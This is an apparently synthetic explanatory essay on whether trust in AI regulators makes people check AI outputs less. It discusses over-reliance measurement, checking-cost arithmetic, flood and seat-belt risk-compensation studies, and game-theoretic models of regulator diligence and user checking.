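# Does confidence in AI regulators cause people to over-rely on AI systems?

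## What it would mean to over-rely on AI because a regulator is trusted

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means following an AI system's output when it is wrong and the person could have done better by checking it or by deciding alone. Researchers have traced it to fluent, confident chatbots, time pressure and users' lack of expertise. Confidence in regulators may be another cause. This is the belief that a public body, or a certifier acting under its rules, keeps unsafe or unreliable systems away from users. Few people can test an AI system themselves, so most have to rely on others to judge its quality. If they trust a regulator to do this, they may check the system's output less, even if the regulator has never examined the system or lacks the staff and powers to examine it well.

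Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, interviewed 20 doctors, nurses and pharmacists in the English West Midlands. They asked the family doctors (GPs) how they would use an AI tool that compared antidepressants for an invented patient with several long-term illnesses. One GP expected to trust the tool highly. "I assume it's gone through the right clinical governance," he said, and he would not double-check it because doing so would remove its value. A trainee GP said she would rather check for herself, because she could not know how up to date the AI was and thought it would make for lazy practice.

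The research team was still developing the tool, so the GP was describing how they expected such products to reach a surgery. "Clinical governance" is also broader than regulation; in the National Health Service it covers the arrangements by which hospitals and practices answer for the quality of their care. But other people reason similarly about regulators themselves. For *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 doctors in Singapore who had used an AI tool that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Many assumed that the tool had been through rigorous validation and regulatory review. They were right, as the national Health Sciences Authority had approved it and the clinic had run its own validation. A member of the public or clinician in Northern Ireland, quoted in *Radiology artificial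 intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, imagined that AI must pass a similar level of testing before it enters healthcare, but wanted to confirm this. The assumption can mislead people when a tool has not had the review they imagine, and most people who make it never check.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Psychologists usually treat trust in AI as an attitude. A person who trusts a system expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is acting on the system's output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist on distinguishing the two, because a person can distrust a system and still have to use it. For example, a benefits clerk whose employer requires the software may rely on it all day without trusting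 it.

People's stated trust in an AI system can be higher or lower than their reliance on it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes people who say they trust an AI system but do not use it. It also reports a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. A survey showing that official approval raises trust therefore does not show that approval raises reliance, let alone over-reliance.

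Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting an output that is right. Calibrated trust lies between the two and rises and falls with how reliable the AI is. Users can't calibrate their trust perfectly in every case. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) point out in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* that someone who always knew when the AI was wrong would hardly need it. Users can hope for a fair sense of when to doubt it.

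Doubt affects reliance by leading people to check, which here means spending time, effort or money to verify an output or a system. The GP could check the output by working through Janet's drug interactions himself, or check the system by finding out whether anyone had approved it and for what. Confidence in regulators might discourage either kind of check.

### From confidence to error

The worry about misplaced confidence assumes a chain of cause and effect with four links:

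1. Confidence in a regulator raises a person's trust in a particular AI system.
2. That trust leads the person to check less.
3. Checking less, the person follows more wrong outputs.
4. The errors that get through are ones that checking would have caught.

Each link can fail while the others hold. A person may think well of a regulator and not connect it with the chatbot on their phone. Surveys can't easily establish this connection, because confidence in a regulator and trust in AI can be correlated without one causing the other. Everett and colleagues note that people in some emerging economies report more trust in AI, and suggest that this might reflect faith in their governments to regulate it. But they also cite evidence that people who readily trust other people tend to trust automation too (the correlation in England is about 0.45), so a trusting disposition could make someone think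 well of both the regulator and the AI.

Trust may also have little to do with how much people check. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists other reasons for relying on a system, such as saving time and reducing workload. A GP with ten minutes per patient may skip the check whatever he thinks of the regulator. An employer may also require a second look at every output, in which case more trust would not reduce checking. Approval might even reduce checking directly, rather than by raising trust. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment, people who learned of regulatory approval were less likely to say they would seek a second opinion.

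People who follow wrong AI advice may have failed to notice the mistake, or they may have noticed it and deferred anyway. Peters and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which randomly generated heatmaps, presented as explanations of the AI's advice, made participants trust the advice more. It was not possible to tell afterwards which of the two had happened when participants followed wrong advice. If people defer to an output they already suspect, telling them to check more carefully will not help much.

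Finally, a check has to be capable of catching the error, but someone other than the user can do it. At the Singapore clinic, doctors who doubted their own reading of X-rays preferred to wait for a radiologist, and radiologists still reported every film, including those the AI had sorted as normal. At the setting the clinic chose, the tool had a sensitivity of 93.2%, so it would miss about seven in every hundred abnormal films. A doctor who trusted a "normal" result without checking it could send a sick patient home. That doctor would have over-relied on the AI, but the radiologist's report would arrive by the next day and the clinic could call the patient back, so the harm may be limited to a day's delay. The same behaviour would be far more dangerous if no radiologist read the films.

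### How to measure over-reliance

Researchers usually give people a set of cases to which the experimenter knows the right answers, let the AI get some of them wrong, and count separately how people respond to its right and wrong outputs. An invented example shows why the separate counts matter. An AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases. One user sees its outputs with no label, and a similar user sees the same outputs with an official label on the system. Each case has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer.

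| | No label | Official label |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | 14 | 17 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | about 1% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 85% |
| All outputs followed (of 100) | 90 | 96 |
| Correct final answers | 82 | 82 |

Under-reliance is the share of right outputs that the user rejects, which is 4 of 80 in the first column and 1 of 80 in the second. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that the user follows. The first user gets 76 correct answers by following the AI and 6 by overruling it, while the second gets 79 and 3. Both users total 82 correct answers, so a label can raise over-reliance without lowering overall accuracy.

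An experimenter who recorded only final accuracy would conclude that the label had no effect. If they recorded only agreement with the AI, they would see a rise from 90 to 96 but would not know whether it was good or bad. These mistakes are a real risk. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance.

Users who are equally accurate can also cause different amounts of harm. Both users make 18 mistakes, but the second makes more of them by following the AI. The label has made matters worse if following a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a right one, as when the wrong output clears a dangerous drug combination and the rejected one would only have saved a phone call. If rejecting a right output does more harm, the label has helped.

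The label also leaves less room for the user's own judgement to correct the AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that when an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their joint accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which outputs they reject. By the same reasoning, a user who follows 90 outputs in the invented example could reach at most 90 correct answers, if all ten rejections were of wrong outputs, while a user who follows 96 could reach at most 84. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares each person with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the same share of outputs but chooses better which ones to accept. This separates relying on the AI too much from accepting the wrong outputs.

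The 70% may overstate over-reliance, because the user might have made some of those 14 mistakes without the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure, which records the user's answer before showing the AI's advice. Under this measure, a user over-relies only by switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. If the user's first answer already matched the AI's, the experimenter cannot infer reliance.

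Suppose that both users started with the right answer on 8 of the 20 wrong outputs. The user without the label switched to the wrong answer twice, a rate of 25%, and the user with the label switched 5 times, a rate of 62.5%. The label added 15 percentage points to over-reliance on the usual count and 37.5 on the stricter one, though both counts use the same final answers. So two experiments on labels can report very different effects even if people behaved the same way in both.

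Most recent experiments ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's; Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of 22 experiments. It is less suited to studying trust in regulators, because it makes everyone think the case through first, and a person reassured by a label might skip that step. Chatbots add another difficulty, since a long conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting errors in the outputs and recording whether people check the outputs, for instance by clicking through to the sources.

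### What "approved" can mean

An AI regulator is a public body with legal powers over how organisations build, sell or use AI. It may be an older body, such as a medicines agency or a solicitors' regulator, whose remit now includes products and services that contain AI. A certification label is a mark showing users that a system has been assessed against stated requirements. The assessor may be the regulator, a private certifier or the manufacturer. Everett and colleagues warn that developers could misuse badges for "trustworthy" AI to win trust they have not earned. A user who thinks "it must have been approved" may have any of three different official acts in mind.

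A regulator that approves a product has judged it for a stated use. The FDA, the US agency that regulates medicines and medical devices, approves a new drug when its experts review the manufacturer's test results and find that the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended use. It does not approve the company. Many medical devices of moderate risk go through a lighter process called clearance, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Registering a factory with the agency does not give a firm any approval.

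Authorising a firm means allowing it to trade, subject to conditions. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts. The SRA sought reassurance about how the firm checks the quality of its work, protects confidential information and avoids conflicts of interest. It also established that the system could not propose case law, where invented citations are a known danger. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. These measures protect clients, but they do not show that the system's letters meet a tested standard of accuracy. The SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, in February 2026, and a spokesperson told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that it had done so in the same way as for any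 other law firm.

An AI product can be subject to rules without any official having examined it. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that sorts job applicants or marks exams. Under Article 43 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, the providers of most of these systems assess their own compliance without a notified body, the EU's term for an independent assessor. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, legislators have postponed these requirements until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products, such as machinery, that have their own safety laws. A job applicant in 2026 would therefore be wrong to assume that, because the EU regulates AI, an official must have examined the software reading her application.

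## The case that trust in a regulator replaces people's own checks

Confidence in a regulator may substitute for a person's own checks because checking takes effort, and someone who believes that the regulator has already kept the bad systems away has less to gain from that effort. By this argument, they will check less often. Even a careful person who weighs the effort against the benefit will do so, and will regret it only if they have overestimated the regulator, so the argument does not depend on people being lazy or gullible.

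### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that checking finds the error, L the loss from following a wrong output and c the cost of the check. On average a check saves p × d × L, so it is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Some invented numbers illustrate how confidence enters the rule. Suppose that following a wrong output costs the user £100, and that a check costs £2 and finds 90% of errors. Checking then pays when p is above 2 ÷ (0.9 × 100), or about 2.2%. The user does not know p, but thinks it depends on the regulator: 1% of outputs are wrong under an effective regulator and 8% under an ineffective one. If q is the chance, in the user's mind, that the regulator is effective, the error rate they expect is

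p = 0.01q + 0.08(1 − q) = 0.08 − 0.07q

The expected error rate falls below 2.2% once q, the user's confidence in the regulator, passes about 83%. A user who is 90% confident expects an error rate of 1.7% and an average saving of only £1.53 from checking, so they skip the check.

Now suppose the user should have been only 50% sure. The expected error rate is then 4.5%, a check would save £4.05, and each skipped check costs the user £2.05 on average. The table shows the average cost per output, which is the price of any check plus the loss from uncaught errors.

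| | User checks | User skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Effective regulator (1% of outputs wrong) | £2.10 | £1.00 |
| Ineffective regulator (8% wrong) | £2.80 | £8.00 |

Skipping the check saves £1.10 if the regulator is effective and loses £5.20 if it is not. If the two are equally likely, skipping the check loses £2.05 on average.

Under this rule, a rise in confidence stops someone checking only if it crosses their threshold. This user would still check if their confidence rose from 50% to 80%, but would stop if it then rose to 85%. Other people face different costs and losses, so their thresholds differ. If the whole public became more confident, some would stop checking and the rest would carry on as before.

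For many decisions, confidence in the regulator should make no difference. With the error rates above, a check that costs less than 90p is worth making even if the regulator is effective, and one that costs more than £7.20 is not worth making even if it is ineffective. If a wrong output would cost £1,000 rather than £100, a £2 check is worth making even for someone who is certain that the regulator is effective. With £100 at stake, a user with only enough expertise to catch 20% of errors would never make the £2 check, because it could save them at most £1.60. Substitution should therefore be most common among people who can check fairly well, when both the cost of checking and the stakes are moderate. The GP who would not double-check the antidepressant tool fits this description.

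Economists apply similar reasoning to deposit insurance, which gives savers less reason to check whether their bank is sound. Game-theoretic models of user trust extend this reasoning by letting developers and regulators respond to what users do.

### Trust in institutions

Sociologists have a different explanation for why people stop checking, one that relies less on calculation. In 1986 Lynne Zucker published a study of how Americans came to trust one another in business between 1840 and 1920. According to Möllering's *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism* (2005), Zucker distinguished three sources of trust: past dealings, a shared background such as family or ethnicity, and formal structures such as professional bodies, banks and legal regulation. Because of these formal structures, people can trust even strangers. Zucker called this institution-based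 trust and argued that the American economy had come to depend on it more and more.

Institution-based trust applies well to AI because most users never deal with the people who built the system. In *Trust and Institutions*, Bachmann and Inkpen (2007) compare the institution to a guarantor who stands outside the relationship and makes both sides more predictable. They argue that contract law works best when it stays in the background and the parties are only vaguely aware that sanctions exist. AI users might likewise feel reassured by a regulator they cannot name.

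Möllering emphasises how much of this trust people take for granted. Most parents do not ask themselves each morning whether the bus driver and the teachers will look after their child, let alone estimate the probability that they won't. If AI users think about regulators in this way, their confidence may be harder to correct than the decision rule implies. A user who followed the rule would start checking again on learning that the regulator had lost half its staff, but one who had never consciously relied on the regulator might not connect the news with the software at work.

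Relying on an institution also means trusting it. Möllering quotes the sociologist Susan Shapiro: "the guardians of trust are themselves trustees". A user could investigate the regulator instead of the product, but that takes effort too, and everyone has to stop checking at some point. In Möllering's view, a person who trusts decides to accept the available assurance and not look for further safeguards.

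If trusting a regulator means no longer looking for safeguards, then it is almost true by definition that trust replaces people's own checks. Bachmann and Inkpen likewise define trust as a decision to rely on someone, not as an attitude. If trust is instead an attitude, only evidence about people's behaviour can show whether those who think well of a regulator check less.

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, tested an earlier step, the link between trust in authorities and judgements of risk. They expected trust to matter most for hazards that people know little about, because someone with personal knowledge doesn't need to rely on the authorities. They asked 91 US students to rate the risks and benefits of hazards and their trust in the authorities managing them. As predicted, trust was related to the ratings where the students lacked knowledge. Few people know much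 about how an AI system was built or tested, so confidence in a regulator could strongly influence how risky they think it is.

However, the study was small, and it measured opinions about risk, not how much people checked. Under the decision rule, people who know least about a hazard may be the most swayed by an authority, but they are also the worst at finding errors, so they have less useful checking to give up. They can still ask somebody else, which makes it more worrying that patients told of regulatory approval were less inclined to seek a second opinion.

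### Flood defences and household preparation

Flooding is a closer test of whether trust in public protection discourages private precautions. Residents of a flood-prone town can't easily judge whether the authorities have built good enough defences. Residents can also protect their own homes at their own expense, for instance by keeping sandbags or altering the building. If trust commonly replaces precautions, residents who trust the public defences should do less to protect their homes.

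Terpstra (2011), in *Emotions, Trust, and Perceived Risk*, surveyed three groups of Dutch residents, 169 and 244 in two coastal communities and 658 in a river area. Those with more trust in public flood protection thought a flood less likely, and those who thought a flood less likely had weaker intentions to prepare. The decision rule predicts this if trust lowers p. Trust was also linked to intentions through emotion. People with more trust dreaded flooding less, and those who dreaded it less had weaker intentions to prepare. In a 2019 survey of 1,855 people in Greece, Papagiannaki, Kotroni and colleagues similarly found that trust in authorities was connected to people's intentions through perceived risk and worry. An AI user might therefore stop checking because a regulator's approval has made them less anxious, even if they still think the system is wrong just as often.

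The largest of the flood studies found a much weaker link with what people planned to do. Seebauer and Babcicky (2017), in *Trust and the communication of flood risks*, analysed questionnaires from 2,007 households in ten Austrian municipalities. They reported standardised coefficients, which give the difference in an outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with one standard deviation more trust. Some of their results for trust in local government were:

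| Outcome | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Feeling that public authorities provide protection from floods | 0.81 |
| Wishful thinking | 0.37 |
| Perceived flood risk to one's own building | −0.33 |
| Perceived flood risk in the municipality | −0.41 |
| Intention to take private protective measures | −0.06 |

Residents who trusted their local government felt far better protected and saw less risk, but were only slightly less inclined to protect their homes. The score for this inclination covered seven measures, from preparing sandbags to refitting the building, and was highest for measures a household had already taken. Trust in local government, emergency volunteers and neighbours together explained only 2.7% of the variation in this score. Other factors must explain most of the rest, perhaps money, home ownership or whether a household can do anything practical. A survey that asked AI users only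 whether a regulator made them feel safe could likewise greatly overstate how much trust in the regulator reduces their own checking.

Even the small negative figure may not mean that trust reduced preparation. Households that had been through a flood rated their trust in local government at 3.50 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the others. A flood could both damage people's trust in the authorities and prompt them to protect their homes. The households were surveyed only once, so the data cannot separate this possibility from an effect of trust. Only 12.8% of the households returned a valid questionnaire, and those at risk of flooding were more willing to take part.

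People could also trust an authority because they want to. Wachinger and Renn (2010), in *Risk perception and natural hazards*, describe research in flood-risk areas of England, where residents wanted to see their homes as safe and society as able to protect them. They expected the authorities to prevent flooding and put off taking measures themselves. Some may have trusted the authorities because doubting them was unpleasant. A busy AI user could likewise decide not to check a system's output and then find the regulator reassuring.

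Distrust doesn't reliably make people more careful, either. Wachinger and Renn reviewed about 30 European studies and found that trust in authorities and protective measures was the second strongest influence on how people saw natural hazards, after personal experience. They contrast the Dutch results with a study in Romania, where mistrust of the authorities and a lack of resources reinforced people's failure to adapt. They suggest that political culture and past experience of the authorities may explain the difference. People who expect nothing from the state may also have little hope that their own efforts will work, which would mean a low d in the decision rule.

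It also matters what people trust the authorities to do. *General and specific motivations* (Taylor, 2019) discusses van Valkengoed and Steg's meta-analysis of 106 studies of how people adapt to climate hazards. People who trusted the government were more likely to obey emergency warnings, such as hurricane evacuation orders. People who trusted flood barriers were less likely to flood-proof their homes. *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2019), a review of risk research, similarly argues that the form of trust matters as well as the amount. In Austria, residents who trusted emergency volunteers saw slightly more flood risk and were slightly more inclined to protect their homes. Seebauer and Babcicky suspect that volunteers talk about how bad floods can get, while local politicians assure people that the defences will hold. Confidence in an AI regulator could therefore increase checking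 if the regulator told people to check. The argument for substitution is strongest when the regulator's message, or its silence, implies that the checking is already done.

### Childproof caps and car safety rules

Economists have looked for a similar loss of caution after governments made products safer. In 1972 the FDA required child-resistant caps on aspirin and certain other drugs. Viscusi (1985), in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, found no downward shift in poisonings from the products with the new caps, and an increase in poisonings from related products without them. Viscusi attributed this to parents becoming less careful, which he called the "lulling effect". Some left the caps off because they were hard to open, and some may have put medicines within reach because they thought the bottles were childproof.

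The increase in poisonings from products without safety caps is the most relevant finding for AI. If Viscusi is right, parents became less careful with medicines in general, including those the rule hadn't made safer. This resembles a halo effect, in which people take official approval of one thing as approval of something nobody assessed. A patient who knows that a regulator approves diagnostic AI might place the same confidence in a general chatbot.

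Adults do bypass the caps. In a survey of poison centres reported by the CDC, the US public health agency, someone had failed to resecure the cap in 18% of the incidents, and in 25% the medicine was not in its original container. But adults may leave a stiff cap open because closing it is a nuisance, whatever they believe about safety.

Later figures on deaths are much more favorable to the caps. The CPSC, the US consumer product safety agency, counted 216 deaths of children under five in 1972 from the medicines and household products that now need such packaging. In 2016 to 2018 the average was about 24 a year. Medical treatment and much else also changed over those decades, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the caps. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency, tried to isolate their effect in 1996 and still found fewer child deaths from prescription drugs than he would have expected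 without the packaging. Viscusi could still be right that some parents become careless, because deaths will fall anyway if the caps stop enough children from opening the containers.

An older dispute, about car safety, has followed a similar course. From the mid-1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib). Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had cancelled out the benefit by driving less carefully, so that fewer people inside cars died but accidents and pedestrian deaths rose. Researchers now call this kind of response risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect. Peltzman told the Chicago Booth Review (2016) that his research assistant had tried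 to estimate how many lives the rules had saved and could not find any benefit.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had relied on trends in published fatality figures, and that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used data over time and found some riskier driving, but its effect appeared to be much smaller than the protection from the devices. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied US seat-belt laws and found that belts saved lives, with no significant evidence that drivers became more dangerous to others. The clearest support for Peltzman comes from professional racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that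 Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers know their cars very well and gain a great deal from going faster, so they have unusually strong reasons to use up any margin of safety. People do seem to relax when a product becomes safer, but ordinary drivers do not relax enough to cancel the benefit.

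A seat belt reduces the harm from a crash whatever the driver thinks of the agency that required it, so driving a little faster may be a reasonable response to real protection. Confidence in a regulator, by contrast, does not make an AI system any more accurate. Evidence about safety devices such as caps and seat belts therefore can't show that people would relax as much because of a belief alone. If they did, no gain in safety would make up for the lost caution.

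In the invented example, if an ineffective regulator becomes effective and the user notices and stops checking entirely, the user's average cost per output still falls from £2.80 to £1.00. If the regulator only becomes better liked and remains ineffective, the user also stops checking, but the cost rises to £8.00. To test whether people behave this way, researchers would have to change people's beliefs about the regulator while keeping the AI system's error rate the same.

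## The case that leaning on a regulator is reasonable

A defender of regulation can accept that people who trust a regulator check less, and see nothing wrong with it, because regulators exist largely to spare people that work. Nobody thinks airline passengers are gullible for boarding without inspecting the engines. If a regulator lets a dangerous product through and people get hurt relying on it, the regulator has failed. On this view, the remedy is to improve the regulator rather than to make the public more suspicious.

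Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, make this case for AI. They point out that most people encounter AI through organisations that build it into their services and decisions, rather than by choosing it themselves, and often don't know they are subject to the results. The usual account of trust has a person judge whether someone is able, well-meaning and honest, decide whether to accept the risk, and then act. Knowles and Richards argue that ordinary citizens can't follow these steps, because they lack the expertise to judge an AI system, can't tell what the risks are and often have no way to refuse. Each new system also gives them more to judge.

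Knowles and Richards say people can sensibly trust the wider set of rules that organisations must follow and the resources for enforcing them. Expert auditors would examine each system's documentation and have the authority to act on what they found. "It is not the public's responsibility to keep AI honest," Knowles and Richards write. They suggest that explaining to the public how an AI system works could erode trust, because people may infer that they have to judge the system for themselves. In their ideal, people would need no technical knowledge to live "both unconcerned and unharmed" by AI.

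In 2021, Knowles and Richards believed that the public had good reason to distrust AI because the rules and the means of enforcing them were mostly missing. They thought regulators would have to earn trust by visibly punishing rule-breakers, withdrawing harmful systems and issuing certificates only after a genuine audit. They list the spread of self-certification by companies among the things that damage trust. By that standard, the EU's AI Act gives people little reason to relax about the many high-risk systems whose providers assess themselves.

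Their argument also works better for people who are subject to AI than for those who use it at work. A job applicant can't check the software that sorts her application, so she isn't over-relying on it when she trusts a regulator, even if she turns out to be wrong about the software. But the GP who would not double-check the antidepressant tool could have caught some of its errors. Knowles and Richards expect anyone who builds an AI component into a larger system to know about its biases and find ways of handling them, and it seems reasonable to expect at least as much of a doctor.

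### Deference and its conditions

The philosopher John Hardwig defended reliance on experts in general in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He believed far more than he could ever verify, for instance that smoking causes lung cancer, and argued that such beliefs can still be rational. A person without any evidence for a claim can have good reasons to believe it if they have good reasons to think that someone else has the evidence. Otherwise, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, including those of scientists. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

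Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient should not diagnose himself after reading a little about his illness, because the doctor's judgement will usually be better. An untrained user who second-guesses an AI system may likewise reject good advice.

Hardwig insisted, though, that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if someone at the end has the evidence. Suppose a nurse trusts an AI tool because the hospital bought it, the hospital bought it because a regulator approved it, and the regulator took the manufacturer's word. The nurse's trust is then no better founded than if she had taken the manufacturer's word herself. Hardwig granted that people can defer rationally and still be misled. A user can therefore over-rely on AI without being foolish, but a wrong output does just as much harm.

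Another philosopher, Onora O'Neill, asks more of the person who trusts. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), excerpts from a series of BBC lectures, accepts that people need trust because no guarantee is complete. But it argues that trust is only worth having if it is well placed, and that "well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance". People can inquire without examining the product itself. O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* describes audits as indirect evidence for people who can't judge an organisation's work directly, such as investors who look for clean accounts and parents who read the school inspectors' report. Audits also give organisations a reason to behave well. O'Neill adds that an audit is not worth having if it leads people to trust the untrustworthy.

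Knowles and Richards hope the public can one day stop thinking about whether AI is safe, while O'Neill wants people to keep asking questions, even if only about whoever checks the AI. Which view is more reasonable depends largely on whether a regulator would keep doing its job well if nobody were watching it.

### When nobody watches the regulator

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, studied this with evolutionary game theory. In this approach the players do not have to calculate their best move. They copy others in the same position who are doing better, so strategies that pay tend to spread. The game has three kinds of player, each with two options:

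- **Users** adopt an AI system or do without it. A safe system benefits them. An unsafe one benefits them less, or harms them.
- **Developers** build a safe system, which costs extra, or an unsafe one.
- **Regulators** do their job, which also costs extra, or cut corners. They might be private audit firms with profits of their own to consider.

A regulator receives funding, b_R, whenever a user adopts. Doing the job properly costs c_R, and punishing an unsafe developer costs a further v. The regulator's payoffs are:

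| | Diligent regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| User adopts, developer is safe | b_R − c_R | b_R |
| User adopts, developer is unsafe | b_R − c_R − v | b_R |
| User does not adopt | −c_R | 0 |

In every row the diligent regulator is worse off by c_R. In the second row it also loses v. If x is the share of users who adopt and y is the share of developers who are safe, the second row comes up x(1 − y) of the time. The average gain from doing the job is therefore

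−c_R − x(1 − y)v

This is always negative. Funding cancels out of the sum because users bring in the same amount however badly the regulator performs. Regulators therefore stop being diligent, and developers soon stop building safe systems. In one set of simulations, a safe system cost the developer an extra 0.5 and the fine for an unsafe one was 1.5. If all users adopt AI, developers do better by building safe systems only when more than a third of regulators are diligent. Once developers build unsafe systems, users give up on AI if it harms them, or keep using it if even an unsafe system is better than none. Bigger fines do not help, because a lax regulator never imposes them.

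Governments could pay regulators a bonus for each unsafe developer they catch. Alalawi and colleagues found that this helps for a while but can produce a cycle. Regulators enforce the rules while there are offenders to catch, and developers respond by becoming safe. Regulators then have nothing to gain from enforcement and stop, so unsafe developers return.

Conditional trust worked better. Here users can see each regulator's reputation, and those who trust conditionally adopt a system only if the regulator has a good one. A lax regulator now gets no funding from them. If x is the share of users who trust conditionally and b_fo is the bonus for catching an unsafe developer, the gain from doing the job becomes

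−c_R + b_R x + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y)

Suppose that all users trust conditionally (x = 1), all developers are safe (y = 1), b_R is 2 and c_R is 0.5. The last term is zero because there are no unsafe developers to catch, and the regulator gains −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 by doing its job. If the same users trusted all regulators equally, the gain would be −0.5. Conditional trust therefore rewards a regulator for doing its job even when all developers are safe and the bonus gives it no incentive.

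Conditional trust can't make regulation work if regulating costs too much. With funding of 4, the simulations reached full trust, diligent regulators and safe developers when regulation cost 0.5. When it cost 5, regulators would have lost 1 by doing the job, even if every user and developer behaved perfectly. Conditional trust could then leave users worse off, because they turned down systems that would have done them some good even if unsafe.

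These results count against the simplest case for leaning on a regulator. One user who trusts every regulator equally does no noticeable damage, since a regulator won't change its behavior over one user. But if all users do this, regulators lose nothing by cutting corners. Users can safely stop checking AI systems only if enough of them monitor the regulators.

The result also depends on overseers earning more when more people use AI, as they would if a tax on AI sales funded the regulator or if developers paid for audits to attract customers. A public agency with a fixed budget would lose no funding if users avoided AI, so voters, courts or ministers would have to hold it to account instead.

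### When users stop checking

Alalawi and colleagues treat trust as a single decision to adopt. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), trust means checking less often, which is close to what substitution means. A user and a developer meet repeatedly, and the user pays a small cost for each check. A check could mean verifying a chatbot's answer or looking up how regulators had audited the system. Users can follow five strategies:

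- always adopt and never check;
- never adopt;
- adopt at first, then check every round and adopt only if the developer was safe last time;
- do the same, but after several safe rounds in a row keep adopting and check only occasionally;
- do the same, but after several unsafe rounds in a row stop adopting and check only occasionally.

In the simulations, a safe system is worth 4 to the user each round and an unsafe one costs the user 0.8. There are ten rounds, it takes three rounds in a row to change the user's habits, and "occasionally" means a quarter of the time. If a check costs 0.5, the payoff formulas give these averages per round:

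| User's strategy | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4.00 | −0.80 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Check every round | 3.50 | −0.58 |
| Check less after good experience | 3.76 | −0.58 |
| Check less after bad experience | 3.50 | −0.32 |

Once all developers build safe systems, users who never check do best, because checking takes effort and finds nothing. Other users copy them, and checking declines. The result is the "unconcerned" public that Knowles and Richards hope for. Whether that public stays unharmed depends on the penalty for unsafe systems.

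If users never check, a developer earns 3.5 per round with a safe system, which is 4 in revenue minus 0.5 for the extra cost of safety. With an unsafe system, the developer earns 4 minus the penalty. That is less than the safe system earns if the penalty is 1 (3 per round), but more if the penalty is 0.1 (3.9 per round).

Checking can make up for a weak penalty. A user who checks abandons an unsafe developer after one round, so over ten rounds that developer earns an average payoff of only 0.39 per round from that user. By the same formulas, a developer facing the weak penalty still does better with a safe system if more than about 11% of users check and the rest always adopt. A minority of careful users can protect everyone else. But each of them would be better off leaving the checking to others, and if enough of them do, the protection disappears.

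Bashir and colleagues found three simple outcomes that can last:

- Developers are unsafe and nobody adopts. This can last whenever unsafe AI harms users.
- Developers are unsafe and everybody adopts. This can last if unsafe AI is still better than none and the penalty is less than the cost of safety.
- Developers are safe and everybody adopts. This can last if the penalty is greater than the cost of safety.

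Only the third outcome is desirable, and Bashir and colleagues conclude that reaching it requires both a sufficient penalty and a cost of checking low enough for users to keep checking at least occasionally. Once all developers are safe, the penalty keeps them safe and no user needs to check. Checking makes users and developers more likely to reach this outcome rather than the first. In simulations with a penalty of only 0.1, the result depended on the cost of a check. When the cost was low, developers became safe. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, and at a cost of 1, developers became unsafe and users stopped using AI.

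Another set of simulations used software agents that learn by trial and error and sometimes act at random. Some therefore kept checking even when it was not worth it for them, and developers stayed safe at higher checking costs. When the agents chose at random 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at a checking cost of 2. A little checking out of habit or curiosity may therefore help everyone, even if it looks like wasted effort to the person doing it.

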